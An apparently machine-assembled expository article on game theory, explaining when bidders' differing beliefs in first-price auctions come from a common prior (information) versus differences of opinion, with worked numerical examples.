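# Consistent subjective priors in auctions: when bidders' beliefs differ because of information and when because of opinion

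## Why bids in a first-price auction depend on beliefs about rivals

Auction theory studies how people bid when each of them knows something the others don't, usually what the item is worth to them. Bidders have to guess what it is worth to their rivals, and their guesses can differ. For example, two bidders may disagree about how much a third is willing to pay. A bidder's subjective prior is their probability distribution over the other bidders' values. Game theorists call a group's beliefs consistent when one probability distribution, combined with what each bidder privately knows, could produce them all. Otherwise, the bidders have a difference of opinion. This distinction goes back to John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s. It matters most in first-price auctions, where the winner pays the winning bid, because bidders can't decide what to bid without some view of what the others will do.

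### Two sealed-bid auctions

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the background paper to that year's economics Nobel, describes first-price auctions as a common way for governments to award contracts and mining leases. Second-price auctions are rarer, though search engines use them to sell advertising space. A Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it, poses the same problem as a first-price auction because bidders can choose only the price at which to accept.

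Suppose the item is worth 0.8 to some bidder, on a scale where 1 is the most it could be worth to anyone. This value is private if the bidder knows it and nothing the other bidders know would change it. The winner gains their value minus the price, a loser gains nothing, and each bidder tries to maximize their average gain.

Under the second-price rule this bidder should bid 0.8. If the highest rival bid is m, a bid of 0.8 wins whenever m is below 0.8, and the gain is 0.8 − m. Cutting the bid to 0.6 matters only when m lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. Raising it to 0.9 matters only when m lies between 0.8 and 0.9, and then the bidder buys at a loss. So 0.8 does at least as well as any other bid for every possible m, even if the bidder's beliefs about the rivals are badly mistaken.

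William Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, made this argument in 1961 and thought it a practical selling point. Bidders can stick to working out what the item is worth in their own hands, which saves them "mental strain" and possibly money. (The argument does need private values. If the item is an oil lease and a rival has better geological tests, what the rival knows matters under either rule.)

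The first-price rule offers no such shelter. A bid of 0.8 now guarantees a gain of exactly zero, so the bidder has to go lower, which auction theorists call shading the bid. But how much lower? A lower bid earns more when it wins and wins less often. If G(b) is the probability, in the bidder's own estimation, that a bid of b beats every rival bid, the expected gain is

(v − b) × G(b),

where v is the bidder's value. Raising the bid slightly adds some extra wins, each worth v − b, and makes every win a little more expensive. At the best bid the two effects cancel, which gives v − b = G(b)/g(b), with g the rate at which G rises. The left side is the amount of shading. The right side consists entirely of beliefs.

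Two bidders each value an item at 0.6 and think that their one rival bids half of the rival's own value. The first considers every rival value between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform distribution), so a bid of b wins with probability 2b, and the expected gain (0.6 − b) × 2b is highest at a bid of 0.3. The second thinks high values are more likely and assigns probability x², instead of x, to the rival's value being below x. A bid of b then wins with probability 4b², and the best bid is 0.4. Each bid is optimal given what the bidder believes.

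*A Bayesian Approach to an Individual Player's Choice of Bid* treats bidding roughly as a one-person decision problem, deriving the best sealed bid from one player's subjective probabilities. But G combines two guesses, one about what the item is worth to the rival and one about how the rival turns that value into a bid. The example gave no reason for the "half", and the rival is solving the same problem with guesses of their own.

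### Types, Bayesian games and equilibrium

A bidder's beliefs also change by conditioning on what the bidder sees. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times the chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall chance of the observation. Suppose half of all rivals are dealers and half are hobbyists, and that a dealer comes to the viewing day with probability 0.9 and a hobbyist with probability 0.3. A bidder who sees the rival at the viewing should raise the probability that the rival is a dealer from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. A bidder who learns that the rival stayed away should lower it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125.

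When two bidders in the same auction both reason this way, their beliefs about each other form a regress, which Harsanyi (1967) described in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. My bid depends on what I think your value is. It also depends on what I think you believe about my value, since that affects your bid, and on what I think you believe I think about yours, and so on without end. Harsanyi blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of games with incomplete information.

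His way out was the type. A player's type is everything the player privately knows when the game starts, so in an auction it covers the bidder's value and also any information about rivals, such as who turned up at the viewing. Harsanyi then imagined a lottery that picks everybody's type at the outset. All players know the odds of the lottery, each sees only their own type, and each conditions on it to get beliefs about the others. The endless tower of guesses collapses into one probability distribution. (Harsanyi needed the players' beliefs to be consistent for this, and assumed so for most of the work.)

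A game written in this form is a Bayesian game. It lists the players, the actions open to them, their possible types, their payoffs, and for every type a probability distribution over the types of the others. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each type, here a bid to each value. A set of strategies is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if, for every player i, every type t that player could have and every alternative bid b,

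E[gain from the bid the rule prescribes | t] ≥ E[gain from b | t],

where E[· | t] is the average computed with the beliefs of type t, and the other players keep to their own rules. Nobody, whatever their type, can do better by abandoning the rule alone.

Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025), in *Game Theory*, stress that players' beliefs are an essential part of the definition of equilibrium, because without them there is often no way to tell whether a given set of strategies is an equilibrium. They also ask why one player should know another's beliefs if these are just subjective probabilities. They describe a situation where this would be reasonable, in which chance picks each player from a large population and everyone knows how common each type is in it. The frequencies then supply the beliefs, so each player can work out what the others believe.

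The standard model of auctions, the independent private values model, makes an assumption of this kind. Chance draws each bidder's value separately from a distribution that all the bidders know. Vickrey compared this to a parlour game in which each player takes a card from a deck whose make-up everyone knows, looks at it, and bids. He acknowledged that giving all bidders the same view of each deck was a simplification. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences considers independence rare in practice, and the assumption wrong for anything people buy with resale in mind.

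The model's simplest case has two bidders whose values are both uniform on [0,1]. Suppose a bidder with value v expects the rival to bid some fraction k of the rival's value. A bid of b then wins when the rival's value is below b/k, which has probability b/k, so the expected gain is (v − b) × b/k. Because k only rescales this gain, the best bid is v/2 whatever k is, provided v/2 does not exceed k, the most the rival would ever bid. If both bidders reason this way, each bids half their value and correctly expects the other to do the same. With n bidders, the same argument gives a bid of (n − 1)/n of the value, so bidders shade their bids less when they have more rivals. With ten bidders, each bids nine tenths of their value.

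Changing the distribution of one bidder's value changes how both bidders bid. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) reproduces a case where one bidder's value is uniform on [0,1] and the other's is uniform on [0,2]. The weaker bidder faces stiffer competition than if both values were uniform on [0,1], and so bids more. By the paper's formulas, a weak bidder with value 0.8 bids about 0.46, compared with 0.40 in the symmetric case. The stronger bidder bids less aggressively, only about 0.43 with a value of 1, so the weak bidder can win an item that the strong bidder values more. This is one of the few asymmetric cases with a simple solution, since equilibria of first-price auctions are generally hard to find.

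The same case shows why the theory requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose Ann's and Bob's values are both uniform on [0,1], and each correctly believes this of the other. But Ann thinks Bob believes she is the strong bidder, with values up to 2, and that Bob takes this to be common knowledge. She then expects Bob to bid like the weak bidder above, and her best reply is to bid like the strong one. With a value of 0.8 she bids about 0.36, instead of the 0.40 she would bid if the true distributions were common knowledge. Her bid changes because of what she thinks Bob believes, even though her own belief about Bob's value is the same.

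Equilibrium also assumes that bidders correctly predict each other's bidding rules. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003), in *Rationalizable bidding in first-price auctions*, drop this assumption. They keep the two uniform values and ask only that bidders be rational, expect any positive bid to have some chance of winning, and be certain that their rivals reason the same way, and so on. For a bidder with value 0.8, whose equilibrium bid is 0.40, some belief of this sort then justifies each positive bid up to 0.48. No such belief justifies a bid above 0.64. A rival who never bids more than the item is worth to them will lose to a bid of 0.4 at least 40% of the time, so bidding 0.4 secures an expected gain of at least 0.16, and any bid above 0.64 earns less than that even if it is sure to win. Careful reasoning about the game therefore limits the bid but is not enough to fix it. Under the second-price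 rule, the same assumptions lead everybody to bid their value.

So bids can differ because bidders have different beliefs about a rival's value or about the rival's bidding rule. Subjective priors are beliefs about values. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives each bidder i a separate distribution for the value of each rival j, and another bidder may have a different distribution for the same j. The independent private values model is the special case where all of j's rivals have the same distribution for j's value.

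### A small auction with two possible bids

Real bids come in steps of a cent or a dollar, and Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues allow only finitely many bids. The simplest interesting case has two, 0 and 1/2. A bidder with value 0.8 faces one rival and believes the rival will bid 1/2 with probability q and 0 otherwise. A fair coin breaks ties.

Bidding 0 can only win by a tie at 0. That happens with probability 1 − q, the coin falls the right way half the time, and the item then comes free:

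½ × 0.8 × (1 − q) = 0.4(1 − q).

Bidding 1/2 wins outright if the rival bids 0, and half the time if the rival also bids 1/2. The gain from winning is 0.3 either way:

0.3(1 − q) + ½ × 0.3q = 0.3 − 0.15q.

The second is larger exactly when 0.25q > 0.1, or q > 0.4. At q = 0.4 both bids earn 0.24, so the bidder is indifferent between them. For a general value v of at least 1/2, the threshold is 2(1 − v), so a bidder who values the item more will bid 1/2 at a lower q.

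Suppose two bidders both have value 0.8 and face the same rival in separate sales. The first believes q is 0.2, so bidding 0 gives an expected payoff of 0.32 and bidding 1/2 gives only 0.27. This bidder bids 0. The second believes q is 0.7, which changes those payoffs to 0.12 and 0.195, and bids 1/2. An observer who assumed that bids reflect values alone would wrongly conclude that the second bidder values the item more.

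Two bidders can agree on how the rival bids at each value and still bid differently, only because their subjective priors over that value differ. Suppose both are sure that the rival bids 1/2 whenever the item is worth more than 0.7 to the rival. A bidder who takes the rival's value to be uniform puts probability q = 0.3 on a rival bid of 1/2 and bids 0. A bidder who puts the probability of a value below x at x² gets q = 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 and bids 1/2.

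But two bidders can also differ on q because they have seen different things. In the viewing day example, suppose that dealers always bid 1/2 and hobbyists always bid 0. Two bidders who both start at q = 0.5 will end up at 0.75 and 0.125 if one saw the rival there and the other found out that the rival stayed away. They bid differently, but if they shared what they had learned, they would agree on q. Two other bidders might also hold 0.75 and 0.125 after seeing the same things as each other, because one has always thought the market full of dealers and the other never has. In the terms of the teaching notes *Bayesian games* (2010), the first pair has a difference of information and the second a difference of opinion. Both pairs would make the same bids, so the bids alone don't show which kind of difference lies behind a disagreement about q.

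## Consistent and inconsistent beliefs

Whether a disagreement can be put down to information or only to opinion depends on whether one probability distribution could lie behind everybody's beliefs. Making this exact takes a little notation. Write t for a type profile, a list with one type for each bidder, and t₋ᵢ for the same list with bidder i left out. Let pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) be the probability that bidder i, having type tᵢ, assigns to the others having types t₋ᵢ. The beliefs are consistent if there is a distribution P over whole profiles such that

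pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) = P(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) / P(tᵢ)

for every bidder, every type of that bidder and every combination of the others' types. Here P(tᵢ) is the total probability of the profiles in which bidder i has type tᵢ, and it has to be positive for every type. Such a P is a common prior. If there isn't one, the beliefs are inconsistent.

One bidder's beliefs can always be derived from some prior. Assigning any positive probabilities to the bidder's own types, and multiplying each by the probabilities that type assigns to the other bidders' types, gives a joint distribution whose conditional probabilities match that bidder's beliefs. Beliefs are inconsistent when no single distribution does this for every bidder.

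Harsanyi called P the "basic probability distribution" and arrived at it by comparing two games. In the real game, players have subjective probabilities, which their choices reveal. In the other, they face the imagined lottery over types, whose probabilities are objective, meaning long-run frequencies that an umpire could record. Harsanyi called the two games Bayes-equivalent if they have the same strategies, types and payoffs, and each player's subjective probabilities equal the conditional probabilities that the lottery generates. He postulated that a player will act the same way in both, since a Bayesian player uses a subjective probability of 0.8 exactly as they would use a known frequency of 0.8. The comparison is always made from one player's point of view, based on what that player takes everybody's beliefs to be, and another player may take them to be something else.

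Harsanyi also wrote the condition as a product, P(t) = pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) × P(tᵢ), which still makes sense when P(tᵢ) is zero. But this form can hold even when some types' beliefs conflict. Suppose each of two bidders has an extra type, E, that is certain the other bidder is also E. If the profile (E, E) has probability one, the formula holds for every type, whatever the other types believe, because both sides are zero for them. Hellman's (2012) *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors* uses the product form, and so counts beliefs as consistent once any self-contained part of the model has a common prior. Requiring every type to have positive probability rules out such cases.

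The usual explanation of the distinction comes from the economist Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook *Game Theory*, which *Bayesian games* quotes. Myerson writes that differences of opinion can't come from differences in observations and "must be simply assumed a priori". His example is two coaches who each openly favour their own team. He also observes that most applied work uses consistent models, partly because they are simpler to define. With two bidders and ten types each, specifying separate beliefs takes 180 numbers, while a common prior takes 99.

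### An odds test for two bidders

Suppose each of two bidders has either a low or a high value, and a bidder's type is simply that value. Let P be:

| | Bidder 2 low | Bidder 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1 low** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Bidder 1 high** | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If bidder 1 has a low value, only the top row is possible. Its entries add up to 0.5, so bidder 1 thinks bidder 2 has a low value with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If bidder 1 has a high value, this probability is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Bidder 2's beliefs come from the columns in the same way. With a low value, bidder 2 thinks bidder 1 has a low value with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. With a high value, the probability is 0.1/0.4 = 1/4.

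We can tell from the four beliefs alone, 0.8, 0.4, 2/3 and 1/4, that a single table could have produced them, because the odds differ by the same factor for both bidders. The odds are the probability that the rival's value is low divided by the probability that it is high. Bidder 1's odds are 4 with a low value and 2/3 with a high value, a factor of 6. Bidder 2's odds are 2 and 1/3, also a factor of 6.

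The two ratios are equal for any table. Let the entries in the top row be a and b, and those in the bottom row c and d. Bidder 1's odds are a/b and c/d, and dividing the first by the second gives ad/bc. Bidder 2's odds are a/c and b/d, and dividing these also gives ad/bc. Beliefs with unequal ratios therefore can't have come from one table.

Equal ratios are also enough, as long as no belief is 0 or 1, because we can then rebuild the table from the beliefs. We start by giving the low-low cell a weight of 4. A low bidder 1 has odds of 4 that the rival is low, so the cell to the right gets 1. A high bidder 2 has odds of 1/3, so the cell below that gets 3. A high bidder 1 has odds of 2/3, so the last cell gets 2. The remaining belief, a low bidder 2's odds of 2, requires the two cells in the left column to be in the ratio 2 to 1. They are 4 and 2, so the beliefs are consistent, and dividing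 the weights by 10 gives the original table.

The only free choice in this procedure was the first weight, and the division at the end cancels it. So these beliefs have exactly one common prior. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* shows that the basic distribution of any consistent game is essentially unique. The exception is a game that splits into separate parts, where every bidder always knows which part they are in. The relative weight of the parts is then arbitrary, but it affects nobody's beliefs.

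If a low bidder 2 thinks that bidder 1 is low with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3, and the other three beliefs stay the same, there is no common prior. Bidder 2's odds become 1 and 1/3, with a ratio of 3, while bidder 1's ratio is still 6. The last step of the reconstruction now requires equal weights in the left column, but the other beliefs have already set those weights to 4 and 2.

If a low bidder 1 thought bidder 2 was low with probability 2/3 instead of 0.8, both ratios would be 3, and the beliefs would have a common prior with 0.25 and 0.125 in the top row and 0.25 and 0.375 in the bottom row. This does not make 0.8 the wrong belief, because inconsistency is a property of all four beliefs together.

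### More types and more bidders

The reconstruction was a walk from cell to cell, using one of bidder 1's beliefs for each step along a row and one of bidder 2's for each step along a column. The same walk works with any number of types. For each step, we divide the probability that the belief gives the new cell by the probability it gives the old one, then multiply these ratios along the walk. Suppose the model is finite and doesn't split into separate parts, and each bidder gives positive probability to every cell their information allows. Hellman shows that a common prior then exists exactly when all walks between the same two cells give the same product or, equivalently, when every walk that returns to its starting point gives 1. Rodrigues-Neto (2009), in *From posteriors to priors via cycles*, calls these requirements cycle equations and proves that a common prior exists if and only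 if they all hold. Harsanyi had already used a condition of this kind for types.

When every type thinks every rival type is possible, we can test whether beliefs are consistent by checking rectangles of four cells, as in the two-by-two case. If one bidder has m types and the other has n, then (m − 1)(n − 1) well-chosen rectangles are enough. That is one condition for the small auction above and 81 for two bidders with ten types each.

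If bidders rule out some combinations of types, checking rectangles may not be enough. Suppose each bidder has three types. Bidder 1's type 1 thinks only rival types 1 and 2 are possible, type 2 only 2 and 3, and type 3 only 3 and 1. Bidder 2 rules out the same combinations. Six of the nine cells remain, and no four of them form a rectangle, so the simple odds test does not apply. But the six cells form a loop. If every type splits its belief evenly between its two possibilities, the product of the odds around the loop is 1, and the common prior gives each cell 1/6. If bidder 1's type 1 switches to 2/3 and 1/3, the product becomes 2 or 1/2, depending on the direction, and no common prior exists.

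A model may also have no loops. In the two-by-two auction, suppose both bidders know that bidder 1 is never high when bidder 2 is low. The three remaining cells form a line, and a walk can return to its start only by retracing its steps. Any beliefs about these cells then have a common prior. Hellman calls such a structure "tight" and, in a chapter written with Dov Samet, proves that every set of beliefs in a finite tight structure is consistent, so an observer could always attribute differences in the bidders' beliefs to information.

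Consistency is also guaranteed in a case that matters more for auctions. Rodrigues-Neto proves that for two players whose combined information would reveal the exact state, as it does when a state is just a pair of types, a common prior exists if neither player's beliefs depend on that player's own information. Each bidder then has the same odds whatever their value, so both ratios are 1. Suppose bidder 1 always thinks bidder 2's value is uniformly distributed, and bidder 2 always thinks high values are more likely for bidder 1. Drawing each value independently from the distribution that the rival has in mind gives a common prior. So two bidders with subjective priors of this kind always have consistent beliefs, even if both priors are very inaccurate.

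With three bidders, a common prior may not exist. Suppose bidder 1 thinks bidder 3 has a high value with probability 0.3, and bidder 2 thinks the probability is 0.6, whatever their own values are. Under a common prior, the overall probability that bidder 3 has a high value would be the average of what bidder 1's types believe, which is 0.3, and also the average of what bidder 2's types believe, which is 0.6, so no common prior fits both beliefs. When beliefs don't vary with a bidder's own type, a common prior requires all of a bidder's rivals to have the same distribution for that bidder's value. In the subjective-priors model of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, this happens only in the independent private values case.

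Two bidders can still be inconsistent if their beliefs do vary with their own values, for instance because they disagree about how closely the values are related. For values on a continuous scale, a handy form of the condition comes from writing P in two ways, as bidder 1's belief times the probability of bidder 1's type and as bidder 2's belief times the probability of bidder 2's type. Setting the two equal gives

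p₁(t₂ | t₁) / p₂(t₁ | t₂) = P(t₂) / P(t₁),

with densities in place of probabilities. So the ratio of the two beliefs has to split into a factor that depends only on t₂ and a factor that depends only on t₁.

Suppose the bidders' values t₁ and t₂ lie between 0 and 1, and bidder 1 believes that bidder 2's value has density 1 + k₁(2t₁ − 1)(2t₂ − 1). When k₁ is positive, a bidder 1 with a high value expects a rival with a high value. Bidder 2's belief about bidder 1's value has the same form, with k₂ in place of k₁. If the bidders had a common prior, the ratio of the two densities would be a function of t₁ times a function of t₂. The ratio is 1 whenever either value is 1/2, because both densities then equal 1, so a ratio that factors this way must be 1 everywhere, which requires k₁ = k₂. The bidders therefore have no common prior if they agree that their values tend to move together but disagree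 about how strongly.

In a model where each bidder has at least two types and every combination of types is possible, Hellman and Samet prove that the consistent sets of beliefs are nowhere dense, so they fill no region in the space of possible beliefs. In the two-by-two auction, replacing 2/3 with 0.66 lowers bidder 2's ratio from 6 to about 5.8, which is enough to destroy the common prior. Probabilities reported by real bidders would almost always fail the exact test, if only because people round. But the theorem does not address how bidders form their beliefs. Bidders who start from the same records and update correctly will satisfy every cycle equation.

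### Consistent, accurate and identical beliefs

Beliefs can be consistent even if the common prior P is false. A bidder's beliefs are accurate if they match the frequencies with which the types actually occur. If every bidder's beliefs are accurate, those frequencies are a common prior, so the beliefs are consistent. When beliefs are inconsistent, at least one bidder must therefore be wrong about the frequencies.

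Consistent beliefs can still be inaccurate. Suppose the four combinations in the two-by-two auction occur equally often in actual sales, so that the accurate belief is 1/2 for every type. The bidders whose beliefs come from the table are consistent, but all four of their beliefs are wrong. In the altered version, changing a low bidder 2's belief to 1/2 makes it the only accurate belief of the four, but it also leaves the bidders without a common prior.

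In Harsanyi's framework, a subjective probability can be a player's estimate of a frequency that the player doesn't know, and the consistency condition doesn't require the estimate to be good. Harsanyi described the common prior P as the view of a "properly informed observer", who has all the information that the players share and none of their private information. Such an observer could still be badly informed if the players share little information, or if they share a mistake.

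Consistent beliefs needn't be identical. The four types in the table hold four different beliefs, all derived from the same P. Bidders can also agree without having consistent beliefs. Suppose a third bidder joins the altered auction, and bidders 1 and 2 both think, whatever their own values, that this bidder's value is high with probability 1/2. They agree about the third bidder, but the three still have no common prior. If they had one, summing it over the third bidder's types would give a common prior for bidders 1 and 2, which they don't have.

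Beliefs can also look inconsistent because a model leaves out something a bidder knows. Harsanyi discussed such "spurious inconsistencies" in a section of Part III and allowed for a revised model in which a player's type includes more than it did in the original. Suppose that, in the earlier table's example, bidder 2 sometimes hears a rumour about bidder 1, but only when bidder 2's value is low. The rumour reaches bidder 2 a quarter of the time if bidder 1 is low and half the time if bidder 1 is high. The 0.4 in the low-low cell then divides into 0.1 with the rumour and 0.3 without, and the 0.2 below it divides into 0.1 with and 0.1 without. A low bidder 2 who has heard the rumour thinks bidder 1 is low with probability 1/2, and one who hasn't thinks so with probability 3/4. These beliefs come from a common prior. But a modeller who describes bidder 2's type by value alone, and finds a low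 bidder 2 who gives probability 1/2 to bidder 1 being low, will get 3 and 6 from the odds test and conclude that the bidders differ in opinion.

A modeller cannot make an inconsistent model consistent by adding rumours without changing what the bidders believe about each other's beliefs. In the altered auction without rumours, bidder 1 is certain that a low bidder 2 holds the belief 1/2. In the version with the rumour, a low bidder 1 assigns probability 1/4 to a low bidder 2 holding the belief 1/2, and probability 3/4 to a low bidder 2 holding the belief 3/4. Bidder 2's current belief is the same in both models, but bidder 1's expectation of that belief differs. The difference between an opinion and a piece of news can therefore lie in the bidders' beliefs about each other's beliefs.

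### Trading probabilities for payoffs

Inconsistent beliefs don't prevent an equilibrium. The definition of Bayes-Nash equilibrium uses each type's own beliefs and doesn't require them to come from a common prior. Harsanyi credited the economist Reinhard Selten with a version of the game in which a separate person plays each type. The two-by-two auction then has four players, each with their own probabilities, and Selten pointed out that this version works even when no common prior exists. With finitely many types and bids, it is an ordinary finite game, so it has an equilibrium as long as players may choose their bids at random. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) studies whether equilibria exist in incomplete-information games more broadly.

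Selten's version also brings out the complication that different probabilities can give the same expected payoff. Each of the four players cares only about an expected payoff, which is a sum of probabilities times payoffs. Multiplying a probability by some factor and dividing its payoff by the same factor leaves the sum unchanged.

Take the earlier bidder with a value of 0.8, who can bid 0 or 1/2 and expects a rival bid of 1/2 with probability 0.2. Suppose the reason is that this bidder thinks the rival is low with probability 0.8, and expects a low rival to bid 0 and a high rival to bid 1/2. The expected gains are the same as before, here split into a part from a low rival and a part from a high one:

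- bid 0: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.32
- bid 1/2: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.27

Now replace the belief of 0.8 with 0.5. To compensate, multiply every payoff against a low rival by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and every payoff against a high rival by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The expected gains become

- bid 0: 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.32
- bid 1/2: 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.27

The bidder has a different belief and different payoffs but makes the same choice. The two versions would agree however the rival bid, because the factors depend only on the rival's type.

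The same change can be made for every bidder at once. In any Bayesian game with finitely many types, one can make every type of every player regard all combinations of the others' types as equally likely, and multiply its payoffs at each combination by the old probability divided by the new one. The new beliefs are consistent because they all follow from a common prior P that gives every type profile the same probability. Every type still ranks its strategies as before, whatever the others do, so the equilibria are the same. In the altered two-by-two auction, which has no common prior, the factors are 1.6 and 0.4 for a low bidder 1, 0.8 and 1.2 for a high bidder 1, 1 and 1 for a low bidder 2, and 0.5 and 1.5 for a high bidder 2. The rewritten game has a common prior with 1/4 in every cell.

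If any inconsistent game is equivalent to a consistent one, it seems not to matter whether bidders' beliefs differ because of information or opinion.

The answer is that the rewritten game is a different sort of auction. In the original, a bidder who wins at price b gains 0.8 − b, whoever the rival is. In the rewritten version the gain is 1.6 × (0.8 − b) against a low rival and 0.4 × (0.8 − b) against a high one. What winning is worth now depends on the rival's type, which the bidder doesn't know, so the bidder no longer has a private value. Raising the value to 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 wouldn't repair this, because the factor applies to the price as well. A dollar paid when the rival is low hurts four times as much as a dollar paid when the rival is high. Nothing in the original description of the sale gives a reason for that. (Bidding one's value is still optimal under the second-price rule, since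 a positive factor never turns a profitable purchase into a loss.)

A bidder's choices stay the same if the probability of each type of rival is multiplied by a factor and the payoffs against that type are divided by the same factor. But if the model requires a winner's gain to be value minus price, the factor must be the same for every type of rival. Since the old and new probabilities must both add up to 1, that factor must be 1, so the beliefs can't change without changing the bidder's choices. Consistency is therefore a meaningful property of beliefs once the payoffs are fixed. Auction models usually fix them by assuming that bidders care about money in the same way whoever their rivals turn out to be.

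Real bidders may not satisfy that assumption. Suppose a dealer's other business does badly whenever rivals have low values, which makes money four times as useful to the dealer then. If the dealer thinks low and high rivals are equally likely, the dealer will bid exactly like someone who thinks a low rival has probability 0.8 and finds money equally useful in both cases. Robert Nau makes the general point in a 2011 conference paper on imprecise beliefs in games that with risk-averse players, the probabilities in a game's solution don't represent beliefs alone, because each is the product of a belief and something else. An economist who infers beliefs from the dealer's bids, assuming that a gain is just value minus price, will get 0.8. When the economist applies the odds test, that number will mix belief with the usefulness of money, so the economist may find an inconsistency between bidders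 whose actual beliefs have a common prior.

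## How consistent beliefs can differ between bidders

With private values, a winner always gains value minus price, so there is a definite answer to whether the bidders' beliefs have a common prior. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues write these beliefs as a grid of distributions, where F(i,j) is bidder i's distribution for rival j's value. For example, F(1,3)(x) is bidder 1's probability that bidder 3's value is at most x, and F(2,3)(x) is bidder 2's probability for the same event. Ten bidders need 90 distributions. Each bidder treats the rivals' values as independent of one another and keeps the same distributions whatever their own value is.

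Suppose only the bids 0 and 1/2 are possible, and each bidder j bids 1/2 when their value is above a cut-off cⱼ. With three bidders, bidder 1 believes that both rivals will bid 0 with probability F(1,2)(c₂) × F(1,3)(c₃). Bidder 2 believes that bidders 1 and 3 will both bid 0 with probability F(2,1)(c₁) × F(2,3)(c₃). Both use the same c₃, because equilibrium assumes that bidders predict each other's bidding rules correctly, but they can disagree about how likely bidder 3's value is to be above it.

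At the end of their paper, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues suggest studying a case between this model and independent private values. Priors would still be subjective, but each bidder's prior would follow from the bidder's own value and a shared "ground truth" P, a distribution over everybody's values. They think bidders often form beliefs by watching public signals, such as competitors' past bids, and that some bidders see more of these signals than others.

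### Why the grid collapses

The proposal can't work if the bidders' beliefs are fixed, as they are in the grid. As in the earlier example with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.6, a common prior requires bidder 1's beliefs about bidder 3, averaged over bidder 1's types, to equal the same average for bidder 2. If beliefs don't vary by type, these averages are F(1,3) and F(2,3), so the two distributions must be the same.

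This applies to every column of the grid, so ten bidders need only ten distributions instead of 90. The values are also independent under P, because each bidder's beliefs don't depend on their own value and each treats the rivals' values as independent of one another. This is the independent private values model.

If bidder 1's and bidder 2's beliefs about bidder 3 vary with their own types, the two bidders' beliefs must still be equal when averaged over those types. So they can disagree about bidder 3 in a particular sale, but neither can always expect higher values from bidder 3 than the other does.

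Consistent beliefs about a rival can therefore differ only if at least one bidder's beliefs depend on that bidder's type. This can happen either because the bidders' values are correlated, so that a bidder's own value carries information about the rival's, or because the type contains something besides the value, such as a report on the rival.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues define their proposal in terms of the first, since each bidder conditions only on their own value, but they motivate it with the second. If every bidder saw the full record of past bids, they would all condition P on the same record, and the argument above would apply to the resulting distribution. Their beliefs could differ only if they had unequal access to the record.

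### A rival who may be strong or weak

Suppose bidder 3 is strong or weak with probability 1/2 each. A strong bidder 3 has a high value with probability 0.8, and a weak one with probability 0.2. Bidder 1 knows whether bidder 3 is strong or weak, but bidder 2 doesn't. Bidders 1 and 2 each have a value of 0.8 and meet bidder 3 in separate two-bidder auctions, where the only possible bids are 0 and 1/2. Assume for now that bidder 3 bids 1/2 with a high value and 0 with a low one.

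The common prior gives probability 0.4 to strong and high, 0.1 to strong and low, 0.1 to weak and high, and 0.4 to weak and low. Bidder 1 conditions on strong or weak, and believes that bidder 3 will bid 1/2 with probability q = 0.8 or q = 0.2. Bidder 2 has nothing to condition on and adds up the two high cases to get q = 0.5. A bidder with a value of 0.8 should bid 1/2 when q is above 0.4, so the beliefs lead to these bids:

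| | q | Gain from bidding 0 | Gain from bidding 1/2 | Best bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1, rival strong** | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 1/2 |
| **Bidder 1, rival weak** | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0 |
| **Bidder 2** | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 1/2 |

The two bidders disagree about bidder 3 in every sale, but they bid differently only when bidder 3 is weak. Bidder 1 gains 0.25 on average and bidder 2 gains 0.225, so the information is worth 0.025 to bidder 1. It costs the seller 0.2, because the price is always 1/2 in bidder 2's auction but averages 0.3 in bidder 1's. The price in bidder 1's auction is 1/2 when bidder 3 is strong, but when bidder 3 is weak it is 1/2 only one time in five and 0 otherwise.

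The assumption about bidder 3 can be part of an equilibrium. Say that a high value is 0.8, a low value is below 1/2, and bidder 3 doesn't know whether they are strong or weak. With a high value, bidder 3 thinks "strong" has probability 0.8, and therefore expects bidder 1 to bid 1/2 with probability 0.8. That is above the threshold of 0.4, so bidder 3 bids 1/2. The same goes for the auction against bidder 2, who always bids 1/2. (Everybody bidding 0 is also an equilibrium here, since someone with a value of 0.8 who is sure of a rival bid of 0 gains 0.4 by bidding 0 and only 0.3 by bidding 1/2.)

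The outcome changes if bidder 3 knows it is weak and knows that bidder 1 knows this. A weak bidder 3 with a high value is then certain that bidder 1 will bid 0, and bids 0 as well. Bidder 1's gain against a weak rival rises from 0.32 to 0.4, although bidder 1's belief about bidder 3's value is still 0.2.

In this example, the values of bidders 1 and 3 are independent. But bidder 1 has seen information that is correlated with bidder 3's value, and that is enough to make consistent beliefs differ.

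### Chance moves that hand out information

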